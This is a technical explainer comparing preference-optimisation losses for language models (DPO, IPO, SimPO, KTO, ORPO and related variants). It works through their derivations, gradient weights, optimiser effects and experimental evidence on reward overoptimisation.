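# Does the choice of preference-optimisation loss matter? DPO, KTO, SimPO and their variants compared

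## Preference pairs and the losses trained on them

Preference optimisation is a late stage in training a language model. A developer takes a model that can already answer questions, collects pairs of answers in which one is better than the other, and adjusts the model's parameters to make the better kind of answer more probable. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), needs a second model to score answers and has to sample new answers throughout training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO and showed that a single formula applied to a fixed collection of pairs can do the same job.

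The formula is a loss function, a number computed from the model's probabilities that training gradually reduces. Researchers have since proposed dozens of replacements, often claiming better results. They disagree about how much the choice among them changes the finished model, and the dispute is hard to follow without the formulas.

### Log-probabilities, fine-tuning and the reference model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the part of an answer already written, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Such products are tiny, so practitioners take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

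$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, also called the policy, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.18 and a log-probability of about −1.71, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. Adding a token can never raise this sum, so long answers usually have lower log-probabilities than short ones. Length normalisation removes this disadvantage by dividing the sum by the number of tokens, which gives an average of about −0.57 for the three-token answer. One of the larger differences between the losses is whether they use the sum or the average.

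Before preference training comes supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer gathers good answers and trains the model to reproduce them, with $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ as the loss. SFT needs no bad answers. When it is over, the developer keeps a frozen copy of the model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and goes on training the other copy, $\pi_\theta$. Many preference losses compare the two through the log-ratio

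$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

which is zero for every answer at the start, positive once training has made an answer more probable, and negative once training has made it less so.

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one labelled "chosen" ($y_w$, for winner) and the other "rejected" ($y_l$, for loser). Classically, people compare two answers sampled from the SFT model, but other models now do much of this labelling. For example, in *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) built some of their data by sampling five answers to each prompt from the starting model and scoring them with PairRM, a ranking model. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. Their prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset used in many comparisons of losses.

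### The derivation of DPO

To learn from pairs one needs some account of how a quality difference between two answers turns into a choice. The standard account dates from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on ranking by paired comparison. Every answer has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and the probability that a judge prefers one answer to the other depends on the gap between the scores:

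$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The judge picks either answer with 50% probability when their rewards are equal, and picks the higher-reward answer with 73% probability when the gap is 1 and 88% when it is 2. Adding ten points to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the gap. The model also rules out cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in their survey, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, that real preferences violate both assumptions.

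RLHF fits a reward model to the pairs with this formula and then searches, by reinforcement learning, for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The derivation starts from this objective, which rewards good answers and penalises divergence from the reference model. The penalty is the KL divergence multiplied by $\beta$. Without it, the model could move towards answers on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or produce only a few high-scoring ones.

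Second, the objective has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

For any one prompt, the objective equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions coincide, so the best model is $\pi^*$. This model gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose the reference model gives two answers 50% each, and their rewards are 1 and 0. The better answer's probability rises to 73% with $\beta = 1$ and to more than 99.99% with $\beta = 0.1$.

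Nobody can use this formula directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every answer that the model could possibly write. The third step is to solve it for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The intractable sum is still there, but now as a separate term that depends on the prompt alone. Fourth, put this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and it cancels. What remains is a probability of preference written entirely in quantities that a computer can evaluate. Replace the ideal $\pi^*$ by the model in training and ask for the parameters that make the recorded labels most probable, and the result is the DPO loss:

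$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\rho_w - \rho_l)\big)$$

Here $\rho_w$ is the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ of the chosen answer and $\rho_l$ is that of the rejected one. Training averages the loss over all pairs. The margin is $\rho_w - \rho_l$, before multiplication by $\beta$. An answer's implicit reward is $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, a score that comes from the language model without a separate reward model.

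Rafailov and colleagues also proved that the change of variables loses no generality. Two reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt predict the same preferences and lead to the same optimal model, and each family of such functions contains one member of the form $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. However, DPO's equivalence with RLHF applies only to the optimum. The DPO loss has no separate KL penalty term, and as Raheja and Pochhi note, the KL constraint holds at the optimum but does not restrain the model during training.

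### One pair in numbers

Take a prompt with two answers and the following invented log-probabilities, read off partway through training.

| Answer | Tokens | Log-probability, reference model | Log-probability, model in training | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 20 | −40 | −38 | +2 |
| Rejected | 25 | −36 | −39 | −3 |

The margin is 2 − (−3) = 5. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, the number inside $\sigma$ is 0.5. Since $\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.622$, the loss is $-\log 0.622 \approx 0.474$. Before training, every pair under DPO has a margin of 0 and a loss of $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.693$.

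With $\beta = 0.5$, the same margin of 5 would give a loss of about 0.079, but with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin would have to reach 25 to bring the loss that low. A small $\beta$ therefore lets training move the model further from its reference. For a given $\beta$, the loss depends only on the margin. If the log-ratios had been −2 and −7, so that both answers had become less probable, the loss at $\beta = 0.1$ would still be 0.474.

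### Four losses designed to repair DPO or do without parts of it

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, designed identity preference optimisation (IPO) to keep the model close to its reference model even when every label on a pair favours the same answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if one answer is always preferred, the gap in reward is infinite, and the optimal policy gives the other answer zero probability however strong the KL penalty. Unanimous labels are common because datasets usually record only one or a few judgements per pair. If people would choose an answer 80% of the time and all three people asked happen to choose it, its observed preference rate is 100%.

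The trouble, on their analysis, is that RLHF and DPO in effect maximise the log-odds of winning, which have no upper limit. Moving from a 99% chance of winning to 99.9% counts for as much as moving from 50% to 91%. IPO maximises the probability of winning itself, still with a KL penalty, whose coefficient they write as $\tau$. For a dataset of pairs this leads, up to a constant factor, to a squared loss:

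$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

The IPO loss therefore has a target margin, $1/(2\tau)$, and penalises overshooting it as much as falling short. With $\tau = 0.1$ the target is 5, which is the margin of the invented pair, so the pair's IPO loss is zero. If the margin grew to 8, the IPO loss would rise to 9, while the DPO loss would keep falling, to 0.371. Azar and colleagues demonstrated the difference on toy problems with three or four possible answers and did not train any language models.

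SimPO (simple preference optimisation) is an attempt by Meng and colleagues to close a gap between what DPO trains and what happens when a model writes. DPO's implicit reward compares the model with a reference. At generation time there is no reference, and the usual decoding methods favour answers with a high average log-probability per token. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO training the chosen answer had the higher average in only about half of their training pairs. Their loss uses that average as the reward:

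$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

The constant $\gamma$ is the lead the chosen answer needs before the loss drops below its halfway value of 0.693. In the invented pair, the chosen answer averages −38/20 = −1.90 per token and the rejected one −39/25 = −1.56, so the rejected answer is still ahead. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the number inside $\sigma$ is −1.68 and the loss is about 1.85. Under DPO, the same pair already counts as correctly ranked. Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5 and a $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.5. Their $\beta$ multiplies per-token averages, so it is not on the same scale as DPO's 0.1. Dropping the reference model saves memory and computation but also removes the KL penalty. Meng and colleagues rely instead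 on a small learning rate, varied data and the robustness of the pretrained model.

The next loss gives up pairs altogether. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, wanted developers to be able to learn from single answers marked good or bad, a kind of feedback that is cheaper and far more plentiful than comparisons. The initials stand for Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, after the two psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people value gains and losses relative to some reference point. Write $r_\theta$ for the log-ratio of an answer. The loss on one answer is then

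$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D - \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta\,(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if the answer is desirable} \\[4pt] \lambda_U - \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if it is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the model in training and the reference model. It represents how much the log-ratio of an ordinary answer has risen, and a good answer counts as a gain only if its log-ratio has risen by more. Raising the probability of every training answer therefore doesn't help, because $z_0$ rises too.

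Computing $z_0$ exactly would require fresh samples from the model, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead estimate it from mismatched pairs. They match each prompt in a small batch with the answer to the next prompt, average the log-ratios of these pairs, and set the result to zero if it is negative. They acknowledge that the estimate is biased, but it takes little compute. Gradients do not flow through $z_0$, so it only shifts the point at which the loss levels off. If SFT has already used the same good answers, the estimate soon approaches zero, and a developer can set it to zero from the start.

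The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much desirable and undesirable answers count, and both are 1 by default. When the numbers of desirable and undesirable answers, $n_D$ and $n_U$, are unequal, Ethayarajh and colleagues advise keeping $\lambda_D n_D / \lambda_U n_U$ between 1 and 1.5, a range they found by experiment. With ten undesirable answers for every desirable one and $\lambda_U = 1$, this puts $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15. They suggest a ratio below 1 where avoiding harm matters most, such as in preventing toxic output. To train KTO on preference pairs, one splits each pair into a desirable and an undesirable example. For the invented pair, with $z_0 = 1$, $\beta = 0.1$ and both weights at 1, the chosen answer contributes a loss of about 0.475 and the rejected one about 0.401, and neither figure depends on the other answer's log-ratio.

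ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation), which Hong and colleagues published in 2024, folds SFT and preference training into a single stage and needs no reference model. Its formula starts from the length-normalised probability $p_\theta(y \mid x)$, the exponential of the average log-probability per token, and the corresponding odds, $p_\theta/(1-p_\theta)$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log p_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{1 - p_\theta(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{1 - p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

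The first term is ordinary SFT on the chosen answer, and the second pushes the odds of the two answers apart. On the invented pair, the SFT term is 1.90 and the odds term is 0.92 before weighting. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the odds term adds 0.09 to the total, so most of the loss at that setting comes from the SFT term. The original ORPO has no $\beta$ either. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) later added one in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, and moved the SFT term into a separate stage, so that they could tune ORPO in the same way as the other losses.

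| Loss | Reference model | Pairwise or pointwise | Length-normalised | SFT term | Extra hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | yes | pairwise | no | no | β |
| IPO | yes | pairwise | no | no | τ |
| SimPO | no | pairwise | yes | no | β, γ |
| KTO | yes | pointwise | no | no | β, λ_D, λ_U |
| ORPO | no | pairwise | yes | yes | λ |

The last column lists the settings each loss adds to ordinary fine-tuning settings such as the learning rate. The division into pairwise and pointwise losses follows Gorbatovski and colleagues. They left KTO out of their study, but it belongs with the pointwise losses because it scores each answer without its rival. In ORPO, only the odds term is pairwise, since the SFT term does not use the rejected answer. The rows differ in several columns at once, so if SimPO and DPO give different results, the cause could be the missing reference model, the division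 by length or $\gamma$, and comparing the two finished models cannot show which.

### AlpacaEval 2, ArenaHard and GSM8K

Most comparisons of these losses rely on a few benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions drawn from five datasets. The model under test answers each one, and GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023, judges whether that answer or its own is better. The raw win rate is the share of questions the tested model wins. Because AI judges tend to favour long answers, the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate, which corrects statistically for this bias. ArenaHard (also spelled Arena-Hard) has 500 harder queries, mostly technical problems with a well-defined task. GPT-4 Turbo again judges, but it compares the tested model's answers with those of an earlier GPT-4 from March 2023. In the version that Meng and colleagues used, the score is a raw win rate with no length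 correction.

Neither test is large. The random choice of questions alone gives a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points for a model that wins a quarter of its 805 comparisons, and about 1.8 points for one that wins a fifth of 500. A one-point difference between two losses is therefore weak evidence on either benchmark.

GSM8K is a set of grade-school math word problems, each with a single correct numerical answer, so it can be scored without a judge. The score is the percentage of problems on which the model's final answer matches exactly. Ethayarajh and colleagues put eight worked examples in the prompt and let the model write out its reasoning before it answers. A pleasing style doesn't raise the score, so a model trained with a given loss can do well on AlpacaEval 2 while its GSM8K score stays the same or falls.

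## Why most losses push the model in the same direction

DPO and IPO respond differently to a growing margin, but both depend on the model only through that margin. By the chain rule, they therefore move the model's parameters along the same line on any one pair. They can differ only in the size of the step and whether it goes forwards or backwards.

Write $m$ for the margin, $\rho_w - \rho_l$. A pairwise loss with a reference model then has the form

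$$\mathcal{L} = f(\beta m)$$

where $f$ is some function that slopes downwards at zero. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, used this form to bring the existing losses together. For DPO, $f(z) = -\log \sigma(z)$. For IPO, $f(z) = (z - \tfrac{1}{2})^2$, with $\tau$ in the role of $\beta$ and a constant factor of $1/\beta^2$ in front. A third member is the hinge loss, $f(z) = \max(0, 1 - z)$, which comes from a 2023 method called SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration). The original SLiC also had a supervised term, which Tang and colleagues leave out.

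Tang and colleagues started from the observation that predicting which of two answers won is a yes-or-no classification problem, and statisticians have been designing loss functions for those for decades. They took three more losses from that literature that nobody had yet tried on preference pairs: the exponential loss, $f(z) = e^{-z}$, the truncated quadratic loss and the Savage loss.

### One vector and a scalar weight

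Training reduces a loss by computing its gradient, the list of its derivatives with respect to every parameter of the model, and moving the parameters a small step the opposite way. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = \beta f'(\beta m)\, \nabla m$$

The reference model is frozen, so its log-probabilities are constants and drop out of $\nabla m$. The step is therefore proportional to

$$w(m)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big], \qquad w(m) = -\beta f'(\beta m)$$

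The bracket does not contain $f$, so it is the same vector for DPO, IPO, the hinge loss and any other loss of this form. The choice of $f$ affects only the factor $w(m)$ that multiplies it.

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) work out the DPO case in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*. To a first approximation, one step changes the margin by the step size times the weight times the squared length of the vector. This product can't be negative while the weight is positive, so the margin grows. The vector alone does not determine whether the chosen answer's own probability rises.

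The table gives the weights at $\beta = 0.1$ ($\tau = 0.1$ for IPO). The last three columns show each weight divided by its value at margin 0.

| Loss | $w(m)$ | Weight at margin 0 | Relative, margin 0 | Relative, margin 5 | Relative, margin 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$ | 0.05 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| IPO | $2\,(5 - m)$ | 10 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Hinge | $\beta$ below margin 10, then 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
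| Exponential | $\beta e^{-\beta m}$ | 0.1 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.22 |

Before training, every pair has a margin of zero, whatever the preference data look like, as Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explicit Preference Optimization*. All pairs therefore start with equal weight under each of these losses, and the gradient of the whole first batch points the same way under all of them. The losses diverge as the margin grows. At a margin of 5, IPO has stopped moving the pair, while the hinge loss still pushes at full strength. At 15, a pair has a DPO loss of 0.20 and DPO pushes at about a third of its initial strength. The hinge loss no longer pushes at all, and IPO pushes in the opposite direction at twice its initial strength.

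One objection to the word "same" is that DPO's derivatives are equal in size for the two log-probabilities but not for the two probabilities, as Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*. The derivative with respect to the chosen answer's probability is $\pi_\theta(y_l)/\pi_\theta(y_w)$ times the size of the rejected answer's. In the invented pair, where the log-probabilities were −38 and −39, that ratio is 0.37. Ma and colleagues attribute several of DPO's failings to this imbalance. They may be right, but the ratio comes from the logarithm and is the same for every $f$, so it can't explain a difference between DPO and IPO.

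### What Adam does to the weight

The third column of the table seems to contradict all this. IPO's initial weight is 200 times DPO's, so under plain gradient descent with the same learning rate its first step would be 200 times as long. But developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step. For every parameter, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient, $\hat{g}$, and a running average of the squared gradient, $\hat{v}$. The parameter then changes by

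$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\, \frac{\hat{g}}{\sqrt{\hat{v}} + \epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Multiply the loss by 200. The average $\hat{g}$ grows 200-fold, $\hat{v}$ grows 40,000-fold, its square root grows 200-fold, and the factor cancels. Unless the gradients are so small that $\epsilon$ counts, DPO, IPO and the hinge loss take the same first step. RMSProp and Adafactor, two optimisers that appear in the experiments below, also divide by a running estimate of the gradient's size.

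A constant multiplying the loss does not always cancel. Many training programs clip gradients, shrinking any gradient longer than some threshold (often 1) to that length before Adam receives it. A larger constant pushes more gradients over the threshold. Clipped gradients all have the same length, so a batch with an unusually large gradient no longer counts for more than other clipped batches. The constant therefore changes how much each batch contributes, which changes the result. The constant also matters when the loss has a second term, such as an SFT term, that it does not multiply.

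A more important exception is that the weight differs from pair to pair once training has begun. Suppose a batch has two pairs, one at margin 0 and the other at 15. DPO adds their vectors in the proportion 1 to 0.36, the hinge loss uses only the first pair, and IPO subtracts twice the second vector from the first. The three results point in different directions, and Adam's rescaling can't restore the pair that the hinge loss leaves out. The losses push in exactly the same direction for a single pair and for the first batch. For the rest of the run this is only approximately true, and the approximation gets worse as the margins spread out.

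### How far the agreement extends

Tang and colleagues put the early agreement into a formula with a Taylor expansion, which replaces a smooth function near one point by a polynomial. Around margin zero,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(\beta m)\big] \approx f(0) + f'(0)\,\beta\, \mathbb{E}[m] + \frac{f''(0)\,\beta^2}{2}\, \mathbb{E}[m^2]$$

Since $f'(0)$ is negative, the second term falls as the margins grow, and it does the work of learning the preferences. The third term, with a positive $f''(0)$, penalises large margins in either direction and so keeps the model near its reference. A linear term plus a square is a parabola. Completing the square gives, up to constants,

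$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\beta' m - 1)^2\big], \qquad \beta' = \frac{f''(0)}{|f'(0)|}\,\beta$$

which is a squared loss with a target margin of $1/\beta'$, in other words IPO. Near the start, each smooth loss in the family behaves like IPO with a target of its own.

For DPO, $f'(0) = -\tfrac{1}{2}$ and $f''(0) = \tfrac{1}{4}$, so $\beta' = \beta/2$. At $\beta = 0.1$ the implied target margin is 20. A squared loss with that target has relative weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.25 at margins of 0, 5 and 15, compared with DPO's 1, 0.76 and 0.36. Most of the gap between DPO and IPO in the table therefore comes from scale. With $\tau = 0.025$ instead of 0.1, IPO's weights would have stayed close to DPO's up to a margin of about 10. The two do diverge permanently at much larger margins. At a margin of 40, DPO's relative weight is 0.04 and the rescaled IPO's is −1.

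Papers also scale IPO differently, which makes them easy to misread. Tang and colleagues write the loss as $(\beta m - 1)^2$, which puts the target at $1/\beta$. The original formula, which Gorbatovski and colleagues also use, puts it at $1/(2\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, Tang's convention gives a target of 10 and relative weights of 1, 0.5 and −0.5, while the original gives a target of 5.

The hinge loss does not fit the expansion. It is a straight line until its corner at margin 10, so its second derivative at zero is zero and it contains no penalty on the squared margin. It limits the margin only by becoming flat beyond the corner.

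At large margins, the weight depends on the tail of $f$. Under the logistic (DPO), exponential and Savage losses, it shrinks but stays positive, so all three have the weakness on unanimous labels that IPO was designed to fix. Under the hinge and truncated quadratic losses it reaches zero, and under the squared loss it turns negative. Tang and colleagues checked this on a toy problem with three answers and perfectly consistent labels. Even at $\beta = 1$, the three losses whose weight stays positive made the model give the best answer every time, while the other three kept it closer to the reference. Tang and colleagues found that all six losses behaved reasonably well on real data, where preferences are rarely so consistent.

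The squared-margin term resembles the KL penalty of RLHF, but in offline training it may not limit the KL divergence. The two have the same gradient if both answers are fresh samples from the model being trained, whereas offline training takes the answers from a fixed dataset. The difference is small when the model is near the reference. Tang and colleagues tracked both quantities while training a summarisation model. The two quantities moved together in a region where the squared-margin term ranged from about 0.03 to 3 and the KL divergence from about 0.3 to 30. At small $\beta$ the model left that region and the link weakened, so limiting the squared-margin term no longer limited the KL divergence.

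### Losses compared at equal KL

If two losses restrain the model differently at the same $\beta$, comparing them at that $\beta$ mostly measures the difference in restraint. A better comparison measures how good a model each loss produces at a given distance from the reference.

Researchers can see when optimisation begins to hurt quality by using a method from reinforcement learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaces human judges with a fixed "gold" reward model, which labels the training data and later scores the trained model. These scores stand in for true quality.

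Tang and colleagues adapted this to offline losses, using an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the gold judge. They trained small summarisation models from Google's T5 family with each of the six losses at a range of $\beta$. Each run lasted 20,000 steps, and they scored a checkpoint every 2,000. For every loss, the win rate first rose with KL divergence and then fell. The six curves looked alike, peaking at similar heights and similar KL divergences. However, the squared and truncated quadratic losses peaked at a $\beta$ of about 1, while most of the others peaked at about 10.

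The Taylor argument predicts part of this. For the same restraint, DPO should need twice the $\beta$ of the squared loss, but the exponential loss should need the same $\beta$ as the squared loss, because $f''(0)/|f'(0)|$ is 1 for both. The tenfold gap must have another source, presumably the tails, where the expansion no longer holds. At small $\beta$ the losses were hard to tell apart even in KL divergence, which the weights may explain. With $\beta = 0.01$ and a margin of 15, the relative weight is 0.93 for DPO, 0.85 for Tang's squared loss and 1 for the hinge loss, so all three are still near their starting values.

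In a second test, Tang and colleagues used the original human labels and had Google's PaLM 2 judge 2,000 summaries. Every loss did best with $\beta$ between 0.1 and 1, their peak results were similar, and head-to-head comparisons at $\beta = 0.1$ were mostly even. They conclude that choosing $\beta$ well matters more than choosing $f$. The best range was lower than in the first test, so a good value in one set-up is not necessarily good in another.

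*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024), which shares its first author with the DPO paper, reports a larger experiment. It tested all 63 combinations of three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC's hinge loss), seven values of $\beta$ and three sizes of Pythia, an open family of language models, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each model first went through SFT and then trained for one epoch (a single pass through the data) on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

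All three losses produced the same hump. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose to a peak and then declined. When $\beta$ was small, most 6.9-billion-parameter runs were at their best within the first quarter of the epoch, and the remaining three quarters made them worse. The smallest model reached much higher KL divergences at the same settings and began to deteriorate almost at once. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning,

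$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

also described the win rates here, with half the error of a parabola in KL. (A parabola in $d$ did about as well, so there may be nothing special about the formula.)

DPO and SLiC performed alike. IPO ended at lower KL divergences for the same $\beta$ and overoptimised less, and its 6.9-billion-parameter version barely overoptimised at all. IPO's results are the most direct evidence in these experiments that the shape of $f$ can matter, though how much they show is less clear. IPO's squared loss pushes the margin back down once it exceeds the target, so we would expect a lower KL divergence at equal $\beta$, and a model that stays closer to its reference has less opportunity to overoptimise. DPO with a larger $\beta$ or an earlier stop could therefore achieve some, perhaps most, of IPO's advantage. With 256 prompts, the standard error of a single win rate near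 50% is about 3 percentage points, which is too large to rule out modest differences at equal KL. The safer conclusion is that a badly chosen $\beta$ does less harm with IPO.

For DPO and SLiC, how accurately the implicit reward ranked the answers in a pair had little or no relation to the win rate. IPO showed a weak relation, but it disappeared within each model size. The loss value did not predict the win rate any better. A closer fit to the pairs therefore does not mean that a new loss has produced a better summariser.

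### Why every loss in the family produces the hump

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the common decline to a problem that no choice of $f$ can fix. Pairs constrain only the margins between answers in the dataset, and far more possible answers lie outside it. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. The loss is lowest when A and B have gained or lost equally relative to the reference. A model that gives A and B 50% each meets this condition, but so does one that gives nearly all the probability to C, which nobody has voted on. Rafailov and colleagues also trained a small network on a toy problem with a single preference, and under all three losses a substantial share of the probability went to sequences outside the data.

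Hu and colleagues prove a related limitation for a reference model that is already ideal on some prompts and poor on others. Under fairly mild assumptions, any minimiser of a loss in this family that improves on the reference for the poor prompts is worse than the reference on the ideal ones. They attribute this to the fact that the loss can almost always fall further if the margin moves away from zero, even where zero was the right value. Switching from DPO to IPO does not avoid the problem, though the theorem describes the end point of training, and a short run with a large $\beta$ may stop well before the damage is noticeable.

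A follow-up paper, *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), tries importance weighting as a remedy. It starts from the same Taylor expansion and examines how the squared-margin term behaves once the model has moved away from the reference model. On a toy problem with four answers, it compares the term's gradient with that of the true KL divergence. The two gradients pointed in nearly the same direction when $\beta$ was large, but the agreement fell quickly as $\beta$ shrank, and at some settings they pointed in opposing directions.

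Their remedy, IS-DPO, multiplies each pair's update by how much more or less probable the two answers have become under the model in training. For the invented pair, with log-ratios of +2 and −3, the factor is $e^{2-3} \approx 0.37$. They cap the factor so that a few pairs can't dominate. In this derivation, the vector stays the same and only the scalar in front of it changes, now depending on the sum of the two log-ratios as well as their difference. Once both answers have become improbable, the pair has little effect on the model, which works like an automatic early stop.

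Nguyen and colleagues tested this on TL;DR with Llama-3.2-3B and a gold reward model, over two epochs and three random seeds. At $\beta = 0.01$, DPO peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined, as did one version with an added SFT term and another with a length penalty. IS-DPO and χPO, which adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty, did not decline. On ordinary chat data at $\beta = 0.05$, IS-DPO's gains over DPO were smaller. Against the preferred answers in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, IS-DPO had a win rate of 74.0% and DPO 71.1%, with GPT-4 as judge. On AlpacaEval 2, the win rates were 6.3% and 5.8%, a difference within sampling error.

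*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also reports a higher peak than DPO's, achieved by adjusting the strength of the KL penalty. Neither work compares different shapes of $f$ at equal KL, so the 2024 experiments remain the main evidence on that question. The newer results show that a scalar weight can matter a good deal late in a weakly restrained run, particularly if the weight depends on more than the margin.

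### Changes that alter the direction

Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. Every update so far has been a multiple of $g_w - g_l$, but four common modifications produce updates that are not.

**Separate scoring.** If a loss scores each answer on its own, the step becomes $a\,g_w - b\,g_l$, where $a$ and $b$ can differ. They are often equal at the start of training, as in KTO on paired data and two other losses whose formulas Gorbatovski and colleagues list, NCA (noise contrastive alignment) and Cal-DPO (calibrated DPO). Partway through training, KTO's weights on the invented pair (with $z_0 = 1$) are still close, at 0.0249 and 0.0240.

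Cal-DPO diverges from DPO faster. It adds squared terms that pull the chosen answer's log-ratio towards $+1/(2\beta)$ and the rejected answer's towards $-1/(2\beta)$, which at $\beta = 0.1$ means +5 and −5. DPO treats log-ratios of +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one the same as −2 and −7, because the margin is the same. In the first case, Cal-DPO raises the chosen answer with a weight of about 6 and lowers the rejected one with a weight of about 4. In the second, it raises both, the chosen answer with a weight of 14 and the rejected one with a weight of 4, because the rejected answer has fallen below its target. Gorbatovski and colleagues have the most careful evidence on whether such differences show up in benchmark scores.

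Length normalisation divides each answer's gradient by the answer's length in tokens, so the vector becomes $g_w/|y_w| - g_l/|y_l|$. In the invented pair, with 20 and 25 tokens, the chosen answer's gradient counts 1.25 times as much as the rejected one's. With 100 and 400 tokens, it would count four times as much. If both answers have the same length, the direction does not change. This difference is present from the first step, unlike the one between KTO and DPO.

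Dividing by length has a side effect when the two answers begin with the same words. The log-probability is a sum over tokens, so a shared opening contributes equally to $g_w$ and $g_l$ and cancels in $g_w - g_l$. If the answers differ in length, dividing each term by its answer's length leaves a remainder, and training raises or lowers the probability of the opening itself.

**Adding an SFT term** with coefficient $\alpha$ changes the step to $(w + \alpha)\,g_w - w\,g_l$, which always adds a pull towards the chosen answer. The relative effect of this pull grows during training, because under a loss like DPO $w$ shrinks as the margin grows while $\alpha$ stays constant. The SFT term also means that Adam no longer cancels constant factors in the preference loss. Doubling the preference term changes its weight relative to the SFT term, and so changes the direction of the step.

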